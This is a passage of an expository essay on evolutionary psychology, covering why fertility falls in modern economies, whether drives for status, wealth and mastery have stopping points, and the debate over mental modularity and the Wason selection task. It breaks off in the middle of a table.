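If having few children does not lead to more descendants in later generations, anyone who sees humans as adaptation executors has to explain which mechanisms cause low fertility. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan looked for them in the way parents decide how much to invest in each child.

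Suppose a parent has a fixed amount *I* of time and wealth and spends *x* on each child, so that the number of children is *I* / *x*. If a child who receives *x* goes on to have *f*(*x*) children, the number of grandchildren is

(*I* / *x*) × *f*(*x*).

With a typical curve of diminishing returns, this is highest when

*f* ′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *x*.

Once another unit of spending would add less to a child's reproductive success than the average unit already spent on that child, the parent does better to spend it on another child.

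Parents can't observe *f*, so their evolved feelings must respond to cues, such as how much more capable a child becomes with further help. In Kaplan's account, which Lawson and Chen summarize, ancestral parents lived where children took fairly few resources to raise, training brought limited benefits and many children died. Even among recent foragers, fewer than half of children survive to adulthood. Parents couldn't control much of this mortality, and spreading effort over several children made it more likely that some would survive.

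Modern economies reverse all three conditions. Almost every child survives, raising one costs a lot, and employers pay much more to people with advanced schooling. Parents keep seeing large gains from investing more in the same child, so they continue when an ancestral parent would have turned to the next one. The made-up figures below show what happens when a parent with eight units to spend responds to children's income instead of their reproductive success.

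| Units per child | Children | Grandchildren per child | Total grandchildren | Income per child | Children's combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 70 | 70 |

A parent who wanted the most grandchildren would have four children, while one who wanted the highest combined income for their children would have two and end up with little more than half as many grandchildren. The second parent is planning carefully for the long term, but judges a child's success by a measure that was once correlated with reproduction and no longer is.

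The anthropologist Ruth Mace emphasized competition between parents. Suppose a school has 100 places and 300 applicants. If some parents hire tutors, the others must do the same or see their children's chances fall. Once everyone has a tutor, each child has roughly the same chance as before, but children have become more expensive. Mace compared this to a runaway process, in which rising standards keep pushing fertility down even where the returns to further investment have become doubtful. She was less sure than Kaplan that the result lowers fitness in the end. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that growing populations and constant exposure to inflated signs of status increase both the competition people face and the competition they perceive. It includes very low fertility among the problems that mismatch helps explain.

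Parents invest more in their children than they used to. In 11 high-income countries between 1965 and 2012, mothers' average time on direct childcare rose from 54 to 104 minutes a day and fathers' from 16 to 59, according to figures that Lawson and Chen cite. The studies they reviewed give mixed evidence on whether time-intensive parenting benefits children, which fits Mace's account better than Kaplan's. Lawson and Chen also suspect that some parents now do too much. Several reviews link intrusive, controlling parenting with anxiety and depression in grown children, although anxious children may also lead their parents to intervene more.

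Both accounts explain a fall from four children to two better than they explain childlessness, since a person with no children has nobody to invest in. A simpler explanation for childlessness may involve contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would have had children whether or not they had planned them, so selection for a strong wish for a particular number would have been weaker. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the work of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, also gives birth control as the first explanation that comes to mind, and notes that access to it is harder in practice than superficial accounts suggest.

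Another difficulty is that, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found, birth rates have recently fallen most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and education, for whom the rewards of long schooling might seem most remote. They concluded that no commonly cited cause accounts for this pattern, and conjectured that modern societies' dependence on large organizations and formal credentials makes a third child expensive and reduces the drawbacks of having none. This partly resembles Kaplan's account, because even a poor family may need credentials for its children once employers demand them. But they reached this explanation largely by eliminating others.

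They also pointed out that children come in whole numbers, so a small change in people's decisions can have a large effect. If every second woman in a group has one child fewer, the group's average falls from 1.8 children to 1.3. Most of the women may want much the same things as before and decide differently only about having one more child.

### Richer people and larger families

Wealth is still linked to having children in present-day Sweden. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing of Swedish men and women born 1940–70*, added up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. Richer men had more children in every birth cohort studied. Among women, those with higher incomes had fewer children in the earliest cohorts and more in the latest. Childless people of both sexes had much lower incomes than parents.

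Sweden may not be unusual for long. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and more educated people to have more children than poorer people in the same country, even where both groups have too few to replace themselves.

The link between men's status and reproduction has not disappeared, which complicates the mismatch explanation. A man who works for a higher income may still be raising his fitness, as successful men did in many nonindustrial societies. However, it is uncertain whether higher income causes men to have more children. Higher earnings may help a man find a partner and afford children, but fathers may also work more because they have children to support, and poor health can reduce both income and fertility.

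Even if higher income causes men to have more children, that does not show that rich men are maximizing their fitness. A man with three children has more than the average, but far fewer than he could have if he can support ten. Kolk's finding also does not revive the adaptive explanation of small families, which requires that people who have fewer children end up with more descendants. In Kolk's data, the men who do best economically have more children, not fewer.

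### The number of children people want

People also have fewer children than they say they want. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed more than 14,000 people in 14 countries for *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025). Nearly one in five adults of reproductive age did not expect to have the number of children they wanted, although some of these expected to have more. Nearly a third of people over 50 had had fewer than they wanted. Of all respondents, 39 percent said that financial limits had affected or would affect the size of their family. Many women in developing countries also have fewer children than they would like, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Global Fertility Gap*.

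Survey answers about ideal family size are hard to interpret. Someone who names three children as their ideal may be imagining a life with a larger house, a willing partner and more free time. They may want three children, but not enough to make the sacrifices that would require in their current life. A stated ideal is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than a plan someone has acted on, for example by going through years of fertility treatment.

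Easing the costs might close some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines* lists as an open question whether generous support for families would help or whether cultural and economic forces would keep fertility low anyway. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, as Aris reported, after its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Incentives have not prevented this steep fall, though it might have been steeper without them.

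If everyone had their ideal number of children, they would still not be maximizing their fitness. *Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan, 2014) found that most people in Europe regard two children as ideal. A healthy couple could have several more, with much better reason than their ancestors had to expect them all to survive. The gap between wanted and actual family size is evidence that people fall short of a goal that includes children, but not that they are trying and failing to have as many as possible.

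### Heritable differences in fertility

Natural selection continues when fertility is low, because people still differ in how many children they have and part of the difference is genetic. *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen, 1999) compared Danish twins and found a genetic influence on fertility, but its size depended on sex and on each generation's social and economic conditions. Genes may affect fertility through health, personality or the age at which someone settles down, so a genetic influence need not involve a gene for wanting children.

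A simple calculation shows how selection could raise fertility. Suppose that women have 1.5 children on average and that the variance, a measure of how widely family sizes differ, is also 1.5. Women with many children contribute more people to the next generation, and women with none contribute nobody. If we pick a random person from the next generation, that person's mother had, on average,

1.5 + 1.5 / 1.5 = 2.5

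children. This is one more than the average for all women. If the same is true of fathers, and if parents pass on a fifth of this excess through their genes, the next generation would average 1.7 children under otherwise unchanged conditions.

Conditions have changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found falling country-specific fertility trends in 219 of them, none of which was leveling off. Social change can easily overwhelm an increase of 0.2 children per generation, and a gene that raises fertility in one setting may do nothing in another. Families also pass on customs, which could affect fertility faster than genes do. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that probably only very religious societies will keep a rate of 1.8 children per woman.

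Selection could raise birth rates again without turning people into fitness maximizers. People with a stronger desire for babies would become more common, because that desire leads to more children now that people can choose how many to have. They would still be executing adaptations, though a somewhat different set. A later invention that satisfied the desire without producing a child could cause a new mismatch, as contraception did with the desire for sex.

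### Goals behind small families

Low birth rates are strong evidence that people do not generally maximize their fitness in present conditions, but they are not evidence that people have no lasting goals. A woman who decides at 25 to have one child, uses contraception for years and has the child at 34 has made a long-range plan and carried it out. Another woman who wanted three may put off the decision each year until it is too late for more than one. Birth statistics record one child for each woman, so they do not show that only the first carried out her plan.

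People can pursue small families with great determination. Romania banned abortion in 1966, and births briefly doubled. According to PRB, fertility soon fell again, while unsafe abortions and maternal deaths rose sharply. This decline suggests that many couples found other ways to limit their families, some of them very dangerous. People who simply did what their circumstances made easiest would have been more likely to keep having the extra children.

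Birth rates can fall even when people still want children. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline to "shifting priorities". They argue that norms about work, parenting and gender have changed, that people have more ways to spend time and money, and that parenthood has become less central to adult life as a result. This explanation concerns how people rank their goals. Someone can want a child but want a career more, or want both and find that the years available for them overlap.

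The same couple may also want few children because they care a great deal about each one. Parents in rich countries have smaller families than their grandparents did and spend much more time with each child. A couple might stop at one child because they have lost interest in children or because they want to pay for that child's education, and the count of births would be the same.

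## Evolved drives for status, resources and mastery

Many people who limit how many children they have still work for decades toward a higher position, more money or greater skill. An evolved drive can keep them working that long if no achievement switches it off.

### Drives with and without a set level

Appetite rises when the body runs short of energy and fades after a meal. In simplified form,

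strength of drive = set level − present level,

with a minimum of zero. A thermostat works the same way. Selection favored this design because further food soon stops helping: a stomach holds only so much, and a very fat forager is slow. Even people who overeat do not eat for ten hours without a break. Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and 1940s, treated all motivation as the reduction of some uncomfortable tension of this kind, according to Psych Web's *Competence motivation*.

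Status depends on how a person compares with others. Suppose a hunter brings home ten animals a month and his rivals bring eight. If the rivals improve to twelve, he drops from first place to last, although he hunts as well as ever. A hunter who lost interest in improving once he reached ten would have fallen behind when others got better, and would have lost any mates and allies that came with rank. Selection would therefore favor a mechanism that responds to comparison with rivals over one that responds to a fixed level of achievement.

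Status is relative, so no amount of achievement guarantees lasting satisfaction, but the desire for status could still switch off at a certain rank. A man might relax once most of the village respected him, and exert himself again only when others overtook him. Competing for first place takes time and makes enemies, so evolution could have favored contentment with a decent position.

### Status and reproductive success

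An evolved desire for status makes sense only if status helped ancestors reproduce. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine could obscure the link between status and reproduction. The studies measured men's status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence.

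The average effect of status on reproductive outcomes was 0.19, which at this size is almost the same as a correlation of 0.19. Differences in status were therefore associated with about 4 percent of the variation in reproductive outcomes (0.19² ≈ 0.036). This link is weak, but selection can act on small advantages over many generations if the traits behind them are heritable. The effect varied with the outcome measured and with whether some men had several wives. Positive figures in the table mean that status helped.

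| Outcome | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Success in finding mates | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer deaths among children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, productivity or birth spacing | 0.00 | 0.15 |

High-status men had more children mainly because they fathered more, and less because fewer of their children died.

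The effect of status on reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 among farmers and 0.29 among herders, and these differences were not statistically significant. Although many foraging societies are fairly egalitarian, the data therefore do not support the idea that selection for status-seeking was weak until farming began. Present-day foragers are an imperfect guide, though, to the ancestors who foraged for most of human history. A comparable analysis of other primates found a much larger effect of 0.80, but it looked only at male rank and mating success. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggested that the effect is smaller in humans because they can more easily gang up on a bully, they depend more on each other for food, and women have more choice of partner.

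The analysis covers only men, and most of its measures are traits that tend to bring status, not status itself. A strong man may have more surviving children because he is healthy, whether or not anyone admires him. Political influence, the measure closest to status, had about the same effect as the others, which weakens this concern. The results show that status could have helped ancestral men reproduce, which is a condition for a desire for status to evolve, but the analysis did not measure that desire.

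People gain status through dominance, which rests on a perceived ability to harm others, and prestige, which rests on a perceived ability to benefit them. Villagers may give way to a violent neighbor out of fear, and follow a skilled hunter because he shares meat and they want to learn from him. A large, strong man may have both kinds of status, since he can threaten people and defend them. Prestige is especially important among humans. Because it often depends on skills that take years to learn, a person who seeks it may look devoted to the craft itself.

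Status had about the same effect on reproduction however it was measured, so a general desire for respect could have served men well in societies that admired quite different things. Buss, Durkee and colleagues, who collected data from 2,751 people in 14 countries for *Human Status Criteria*, expect more specific mechanisms. They liken people's standards for granting status to the separate tastes for sugar, fat, salt and protein, each of which solved a different problem. If they are right, there are limits to what a culture can make prestigious.

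### Whether status is a fundamental motive

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone who seems useful to them. This definition includes prestige but not dominance. In the review, a motive counts as fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it produces a wide range of goal-directed behavior, if it appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, and if it does not derive from another motive. The desire for status would not meet the last criterion if people wanted status only because it brings something else, such as friends.

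They concluded that status meets all four criteria. In groups of friends, coworkers and neighbors, people with more status reported greater well-being (average standardized coefficient 0.45), and self-reported status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. When business students graduated and took jobs, they became happier if they gained status among their new colleagues and less happy if they lost it. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of other needs did.

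Some of this evidence relies on self-reports, and cheerful people may overestimate how much others respect them. Peer ratings reduce this problem, as does an experiment in which people imagined meeting someone far above or below them in status. The people it made feel higher in status reported greater well-being afterward, but this shows only a short-term effect.

Hunger would also meet the four criteria for a fundamental motive, so a fundamental motive can have a stopping point. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how strongly they want status. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their status as high had better psychological health, while those who aspired to higher status had worse. Perhaps the gap between the status people have and the status they want troubles them, though anxious people may also aspire to higher status.

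### Mastery

A child who has learned to stack three blocks tries four, even with no rival present. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that Hull's theory could not explain such behavior. He proposed an "effectance" motive, a tendency to explore and influence one's surroundings. This motive builds competence, the capacity to deal with those surroundings effectively. In his account, it is most active when no bodily need is urgent. It improves a person's abilities instead of restoring the body to a set state, so it has no obvious stopping point, as hunger does when the stomach is full. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause."

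Experiments in the 1950s had already challenged Hull's theory. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was something to handle, and rats pressed a bar to turn on a light. Two researchers looked for a learned drive based on hunger, but failed to find one and found learning motivated by exploration instead. This counts against a possible defense of Hull, that animals explore because exploring has led to food in the past.

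Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory includes three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). Deci and Ryan (2000) argued that psychologists must consider these needs to understand why people pursue goals. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an article on Deci's early experiments, calls them the psychological equivalents of the bodily needs for food, water and sex.

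In one of those experiments, published in 1971, college students worked on a block puzzle in three sessions. Deci paid half of them for each solution in the second session only. In every session he left the room for several minutes and secretly observed whether they kept working on the puzzle when they were free to do something else. After the payments stopped, the paid students spent less time on the puzzle than before, and the others did not. In another experiment, praise had no such effect. Deci concluded that people have an interest in such tasks and that payment can weaken it. The payment experiment had only a dozen students in each group, so it is better evidence that the interest exists than of how much payment weakens it.

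Deci's free period also suggests a way to separate mastery from status. A violinist who practices difficult pieces that nobody will hear is probably not doing it for applause, though she may expect the practice to show in later concerts. The desire for mastery can last for decades because a task becomes less absorbing as it gets easier. A climber who can manage every route on the local cliff has to find a harder one to get the same satisfaction. Neither the theory nor these short experiments establish that most people keep looking for harder challenges, and many settle for being good enough.

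### Whether people want unlimited wealth

Economics textbooks commonly state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this by asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would need for it. Participants chose among hypothetical lottery prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

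In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought that $10 million or less would be enough. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 percent of people wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence. A country's level of economic development did not predict whether its people had limited wants, but countries still differed widely. According to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*, about half the people in Argentina, India and Russia would have settled for €900,000 or less, while most Americans wanted at least €95 million.

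If people answered sincerely, most do not want unlimited wealth. But a limit of $10 million makes little difference to someone who will never come near it. A person who saves $20,000 a year and earns 5 percent on it would need about 67 years to get there, so they could want more money throughout their working life even if their desire for it is limited. The prizes also required no work, and a person might accept $10 million as a gift but stop working for more at $500,000. The answers also don't show what people would want after living among others with $10 million.

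Economists who objected to the study cited Richard Easterlin's work on American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, such as a vacation home or a second car, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people continued to want about two more goods than they had. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the full data on 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

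A list of ten goods cannot show whether the desire for wealth has a limit, since someone who owns all ten may still want a yacht. Economists raised this objection, and Bain replied in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that they had accepted Easterlin's result despite the list. Bain also reported that only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and neither of these answers depends on the list. Most people's desire for wealth therefore seems to have a limit, though often a high one, while a minority's seems open-ended.

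### Income and well-being

If the drive for money works by making people feel better, it might weaken at any income where more money no longer does. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021, using 1.7 million reports from 33,391 working adults, who were asked on their phones how they felt at that moment. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalyzed these data with Mellers. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) reports that happiness leveled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above that income than below it. The 2010 survey had missed this because its yes-or-no questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy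 ones.

The effect is small, though the data show no clear income at which it stops. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That range covers about four doublings of income, so each doubling went with a little over one point. On that pattern, the gain associated with an extra $10,000 shrinks steadily as income rises, from about a third of a point at $50,000 to less than a tenth of a point at $200,000.

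Later work has not settled whether happiness levels off at very high incomes. In 2024 Bennedsen estimated from the data where the pattern changed and found a plateau above about $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, pointed out that Bennedsen had fitted two lines that did not meet, which implied a jump in happiness at $200,000. When they required the lines to meet, happiness kept rising past that income and the best-fitting break moved to $500,000. Only one income bracket lies above $500,000, so the data contain little information about happiness beyond that point. Killingsworth has also compared these adults with millionaires and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction near 6 on a seven-point scale, while people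 on low incomes rated theirs just above 4. These ratings measure satisfaction with life as a whole, not how people felt from moment to moment.

These findings are all correlations, but lotteries are closer to an experiment. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players and found that for more than a decade, winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had not won. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

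### Long effort without a long plan

An open-ended drive can produce a long career from a series of short-range decisions. Suppose a girl of 16 washes dishes in a restaurant and sees that the cooks get more respect than she does. She learns to prepare vegetables quickly and becomes a cook. She now compares herself with cooks who can make difficult sauces, and feels like a beginner again. She learns sauces, then runs a section, then runs the kitchen. At 45 she owns two restaurants and envies a friend who owns five. She never looked more than two years ahead, although her biography reads as if she had followed a plan.

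Her success puts her among more accomplished people, so she now compares herself with them. The business students' happiness changed with their standing among new colleagues, which is evidence that such moves matter. Income seems to work similarly. Anderson and colleagues cite studies from England, Denmark and the United States in which people were more satisfied if they earned more than others in their area, so a raise may do less for someone who then moves to a richer neighborhood. People also get used to what they have. *Money and happiness* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than 7,600 Americans and South Koreans in which present well-being depended much more on people's satisfaction with their finances than on their income, although higher earners fared better in later years.

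Satisfaction does not always reset completely. The lottery winners stayed more satisfied, perhaps because many kept comparing themselves with the same neighbors. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* likewise notes that people adapt fully to some large life changes but not to others, such as unemployment. A drive can still be open-ended when some satisfaction lasts, as long as another step up remains attractive.

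The weakness of the cook's method is that every move has to look like an improvement within a year or two. A respected head nurse of 35 who used it would not become a medical student, because she would have less money and standing for a decade. To make that move, she would have to imagine being a doctor and give that prospect weight. Even then, status may be what attracts her to medicine.

### Telling a drive from a plan

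Both explanations fit long effort, so a researcher would have to look at cases where the two lead to different behavior. The table compares a person who acts step by step on a desire for status with one who has a plan for a particular result.

| What happens | Desire for status, step by step | Plan with a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| The person reaches a target stated in advance | Effort continues toward a higher target | Effort on that project stops |
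| Rivals improve, but the target is no harder to reach | Effort increases | Effort stays about the same |
| The next step would lower the person's standing for years | The person avoids it | The person takes it |
| The usual route closes | The person moves to any field that offers respect | The person looks for another route to the same result |

The first test is the simplest, but its results can mislead. Suppose a man says at 30 that he will retire when he has $2 million, reaches that sum at 52 and keeps working. He may have started comparing himself with richer people, but he may also enjoy his job, or have learned that his daughter needs expensive care. Asking him every few years what he is aiming for and why would help distinguish these explanations. If his target rose after he joined a richer circle of friends, and his expected expenses had not changed, a drive would be the better explanation.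 If he stopped at $2 million, he might have carried out his plan or might just be tired. Bain and Bongiorno's respondents named the sums they wanted, but they were not followed to see whether any stopped after reaching them.

The same person can follow a long-range plan at one time and a drive for status at another. A woman who decides at 18 to become a surgeon is following a plan until she qualifies at 33. She may then spend the next thirty years trying to outdo her fellow surgeons.

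## Specialized mental mechanisms and general reasoning

Someone may go to medical school because they want status, but they still have to learn chemistry. Surgeons and bridge engineers use ideas that none of their distant ancestors had, yet they also crave sugar and feel no attraction to the people they grew up with. Some psychologists think a large collection of specialized mechanisms is enough to explain all of this, including the engineering. Others think people also have a general ability to reason, which they can apply to almost any subject.

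### Two meanings of "module"

A module is a mental mechanism specialized for one kind of problem or input. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the term in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which dealt mainly with perception and language. He thought modules tend to be fast and automatic, but their essential feature is encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot draw on everything the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures the lines with a ruler still sees one as longer, because what they have learned does not affect what they see.

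Fodor contrasted modules with central systems, which people use to think and solve problems. When people decide what to believe, a fact from any field may be relevant. An engineer who wonders why a bridge is vibrating may consider the wind, the traffic, a loose bolt or something she once read about organ pipes. Fodor concluded that central systems are not encapsulated, and so are not modules.

Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, use "module" more loosely, to mean any mechanism that natural selection has specialized for a function, whether or not it is automatic or encapsulated. A module can have access to a great deal of information, as a search engine has access to the whole internet, as long as it processes that information in a specialized way. It accepts only inputs in a certain format, which makes it "domain-specific" in their sense. They apply the term "domain-specific"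 even to the logical rule for inferring "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*", because the rule works only on if–then statements.

A mechanism for handling if–then statements could help someone reason about cheats, chemicals or bridges. If such a mechanism counts as a module, a mind made entirely of modules could still contain very general ones. Carruthers, a philosopher who defends a modular view, thinks researchers should let a proper understanding of "module" come out of their research rather than fix the term's meaning in advance.

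### The case for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the view that all or most of the mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and make decisions. Its defenders often compare the mind with the body, which has a heart and a liver instead of one all-purpose organ. The mind also has to solve different problems, and a preference for sweetness helps in choosing food but not a mate. Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, therefore expect animals to have specialized ways of learning about the things that mattered most to their ancestors.

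Specialized mechanisms can also contain knowledge that a learner could not easily get from experience. The sentences a child hears are compatible with an unlimited number of grammars, so a child with no expectations about language would not know which to choose. Barrett and Kurzban apply the same reasoning to decisions, where the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Suppose someone needs a ten-step plan and has 20 possible actions at each step. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible plans, and checking them all at a million per second would take about four months. If the person already knew which three actions were sensible at each step, there would be only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans to check, which would take less than a tenth of a second.

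This argument rules out a learner that starts with no assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions must be narrow. A very general method, such as breaking a large problem into smaller ones, also helps. If the ten-step plan divides into two halves that the person can work out separately, they have only 2 × 20⁵, or 6.4 million, possibilities to check, which would take about six seconds. The same method works for cooking a feast or building a bridge, although someone still has to find a good place to divide the problem.

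The comparison with bodily organs has a similar limit. In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) object to the assumption that each evolutionary problem has its own mental mechanism. People use their hands to gather food, make tools and hold babies. Likewise, a single ability to remember who did what might help them choose friends, repay favors and avoid enemies.

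### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for a specialized reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter gives a rule, such as "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asks people which cards they must turn over to test it. Another version uses the rule "If you are drinking alcohol, you must be over eighteen", and each card shows a person's drink on one side and their age on the other.

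| Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Could the other side break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes |
| K | Cola | No |
| 2 | Aged 25 | No |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Yes |

The two versions have the same logical structure, but people do much better on the one about drinking. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported that only 4 percent of people given abstract rules chose the two correct cards. Another 46 percent chose the cards the rule mentions, here the A and the 2, and 33 percent chose only the A.

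Leda Cosmides proposed that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. Among hunter-gatherers, exchanging favors would have been worthwhile only if people could spot those who took a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Familiarity could also explain success with the drinking rule, so she used unfamiliar rules in experiments published in 1989. One rule, from an invented culture, was that a man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. When the story presented the root as a privilege men had to qualify for, about three-quarters of students chose correctly. When the rule only described which men ate the root, about a fifth did.

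Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found in 1992 that people's choices also depend on whose side they take. Barrett and Kurzban illustrate this with the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension." People who imagine being a worker look for employees who served 15 years and got nothing, which is also the logically correct check. People who imagine being the employer look for employees who got a pension without serving long enough. This is a logical mistake, since the rule does not cover people with shorter service, but it is how an employer would catch a cheat. The result is hard to explain if people are simply better at logic when the subject interests them.

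In a rival theory, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation from everyday life, such as "To do *A*, you must first satisfy *P*." Cosmides argued that these patterns work only when the action is a benefit and the condition is a cost or requirement. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, replied that this stretches the idea of a cost. For example, a rule might allow people to donate blood only if they are HIV-negative, but being HIV-negative is a precondition rather than a cost. She also pointed out that Gigerenzer and Hug's results contradict Cosmides's original prediction, because a social contract did not improve performance unless people took the side of someone who could be cheated.

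Lloyd's more basic objection was that these experiments test how people reason, not where that reasoning came from. A child who has often had to wait for a turn on the swing has had many chances to learn about cheating. Cosmides and Tooby argued that people's intuitions about exchange develop without explicit instruction, but Lloyd answered that other primates also acquire complex social skills with little explicit instruction. She suggested finding out which experiences the learned patterns depend on, then checking whether people in cultures without those experiences reason differently. This test could distinguish the two theories better than another card experiment.

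Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a third explanation in 1995. They argued that people pick the cards that seem most relevant, meaning those they expect to give the most information for the least effort. The vowel rule draws attention to vowels and even numbers because it mentions them, whereas a story about under-age drinking immediately brings the rule-breaker to mind. The three researchers wrote rules that had nothing to do with exchange but made the exception easy to think of, and most people then chose correctly. Sperber therefore rejected the task as evidence for massive modularity, although he is a leading defender of that view.

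Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird compared sixteen theories of the selection task in *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*. According to Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, their analysis of 228 experiments supports an account in which people intuitively choose cards that match the rule and choose possible counterexamples when they deliberate. This account does not require a mechanism for detecting cheats. The experiments establish that people reason better about some subjects than others, and Gigerenzer and Hug's results suggest that the prospect of being cheated matters, but the experiments do not establish that natural selection built a separate mechanism for detecting cheats.

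### Evidence for general mechanisms

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at mentally rotating shapes. Egeland (2024) explains in *Making sense of the modularity debate* that most intelligence researchers attribute this pattern to a general ability that works alongside more specialized ones, whereas many evolutionary psychologists favor multiple, independent intelligences. If these intelligences were fully independent, we would not expect the scores to correlate.

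The correlations between test scores could also arise without a general ability. If each test draws on ten independent, equally important skills, and any two tests share four of them but no skill contributes to every test, the scores on any two tests will still have a correlation of 4/10, or 0.4. Poor health in childhood could also produce correlations by impairing many mechanisms at once. The correlations are therefore evidence against a mind of entirely separate parts, but they do not show whether the parts share one reasoner, several components or only a common history.

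Brain imaging provides more direct evidence that different mental tasks share mechanisms. The neuroscientist John Duncan identified frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many kinds of demanding tasks. In a 2013 study with Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher, he found that the same small regions within each person's brain responded to difficulty in tasks as different as arithmetic and remembering locations. These regions may hold information and keep track of steps while more specialized regions handle the rest of the task. Even so, this overlap would not occur if the mechanisms behind these tasks shared nothing.

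People also succeed in fields with no ancestral counterpart, which is a further argument for general reasoning. Two critics of massive modularity, Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, doubted that modules could solve new problems, since natural selection could not have prepared responses to such problems. Barrett and Kurzban answered that a module can process anything that meets its input criteria. Driving may use mechanisms for avoiding collisions, chess may use mechanisms for outwitting other people, and reading may use mechanisms for recognizing objects. Modules can also combine in new ways. The immune system similarly defeats germs that no ancestor encountered by producing a huge variety of cells, each of which recognizes a specific target.

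This reply works better for driving than for designing a bridge. A driver can see another car approaching, but an engineer has to work out the load on a beam that does not exist yet, using symbols she learned at school. She may picture the beam with an old mechanism for handling objects, but she also has to connect that picture with algebra, the price of steel and the local building code. If modules can combine this freely, the mind as a whole is a general reasoner, even if each module is specialized. Cosmides and Tooby accept part of this point. In a chapter on human intelligence, they attribute that intelligence partly to adaptations for handling temporary and local information within a mind of many modules. For example, a forager needs to remember that a certain pool is safe to drink from only after rain.

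### Whether the two sides disagree

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that most of the dispute over modularity is a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels for describing a mind.

| Level | What a description mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A person with beliefs, desires and experiences | "I noticed that he had cheated me" |
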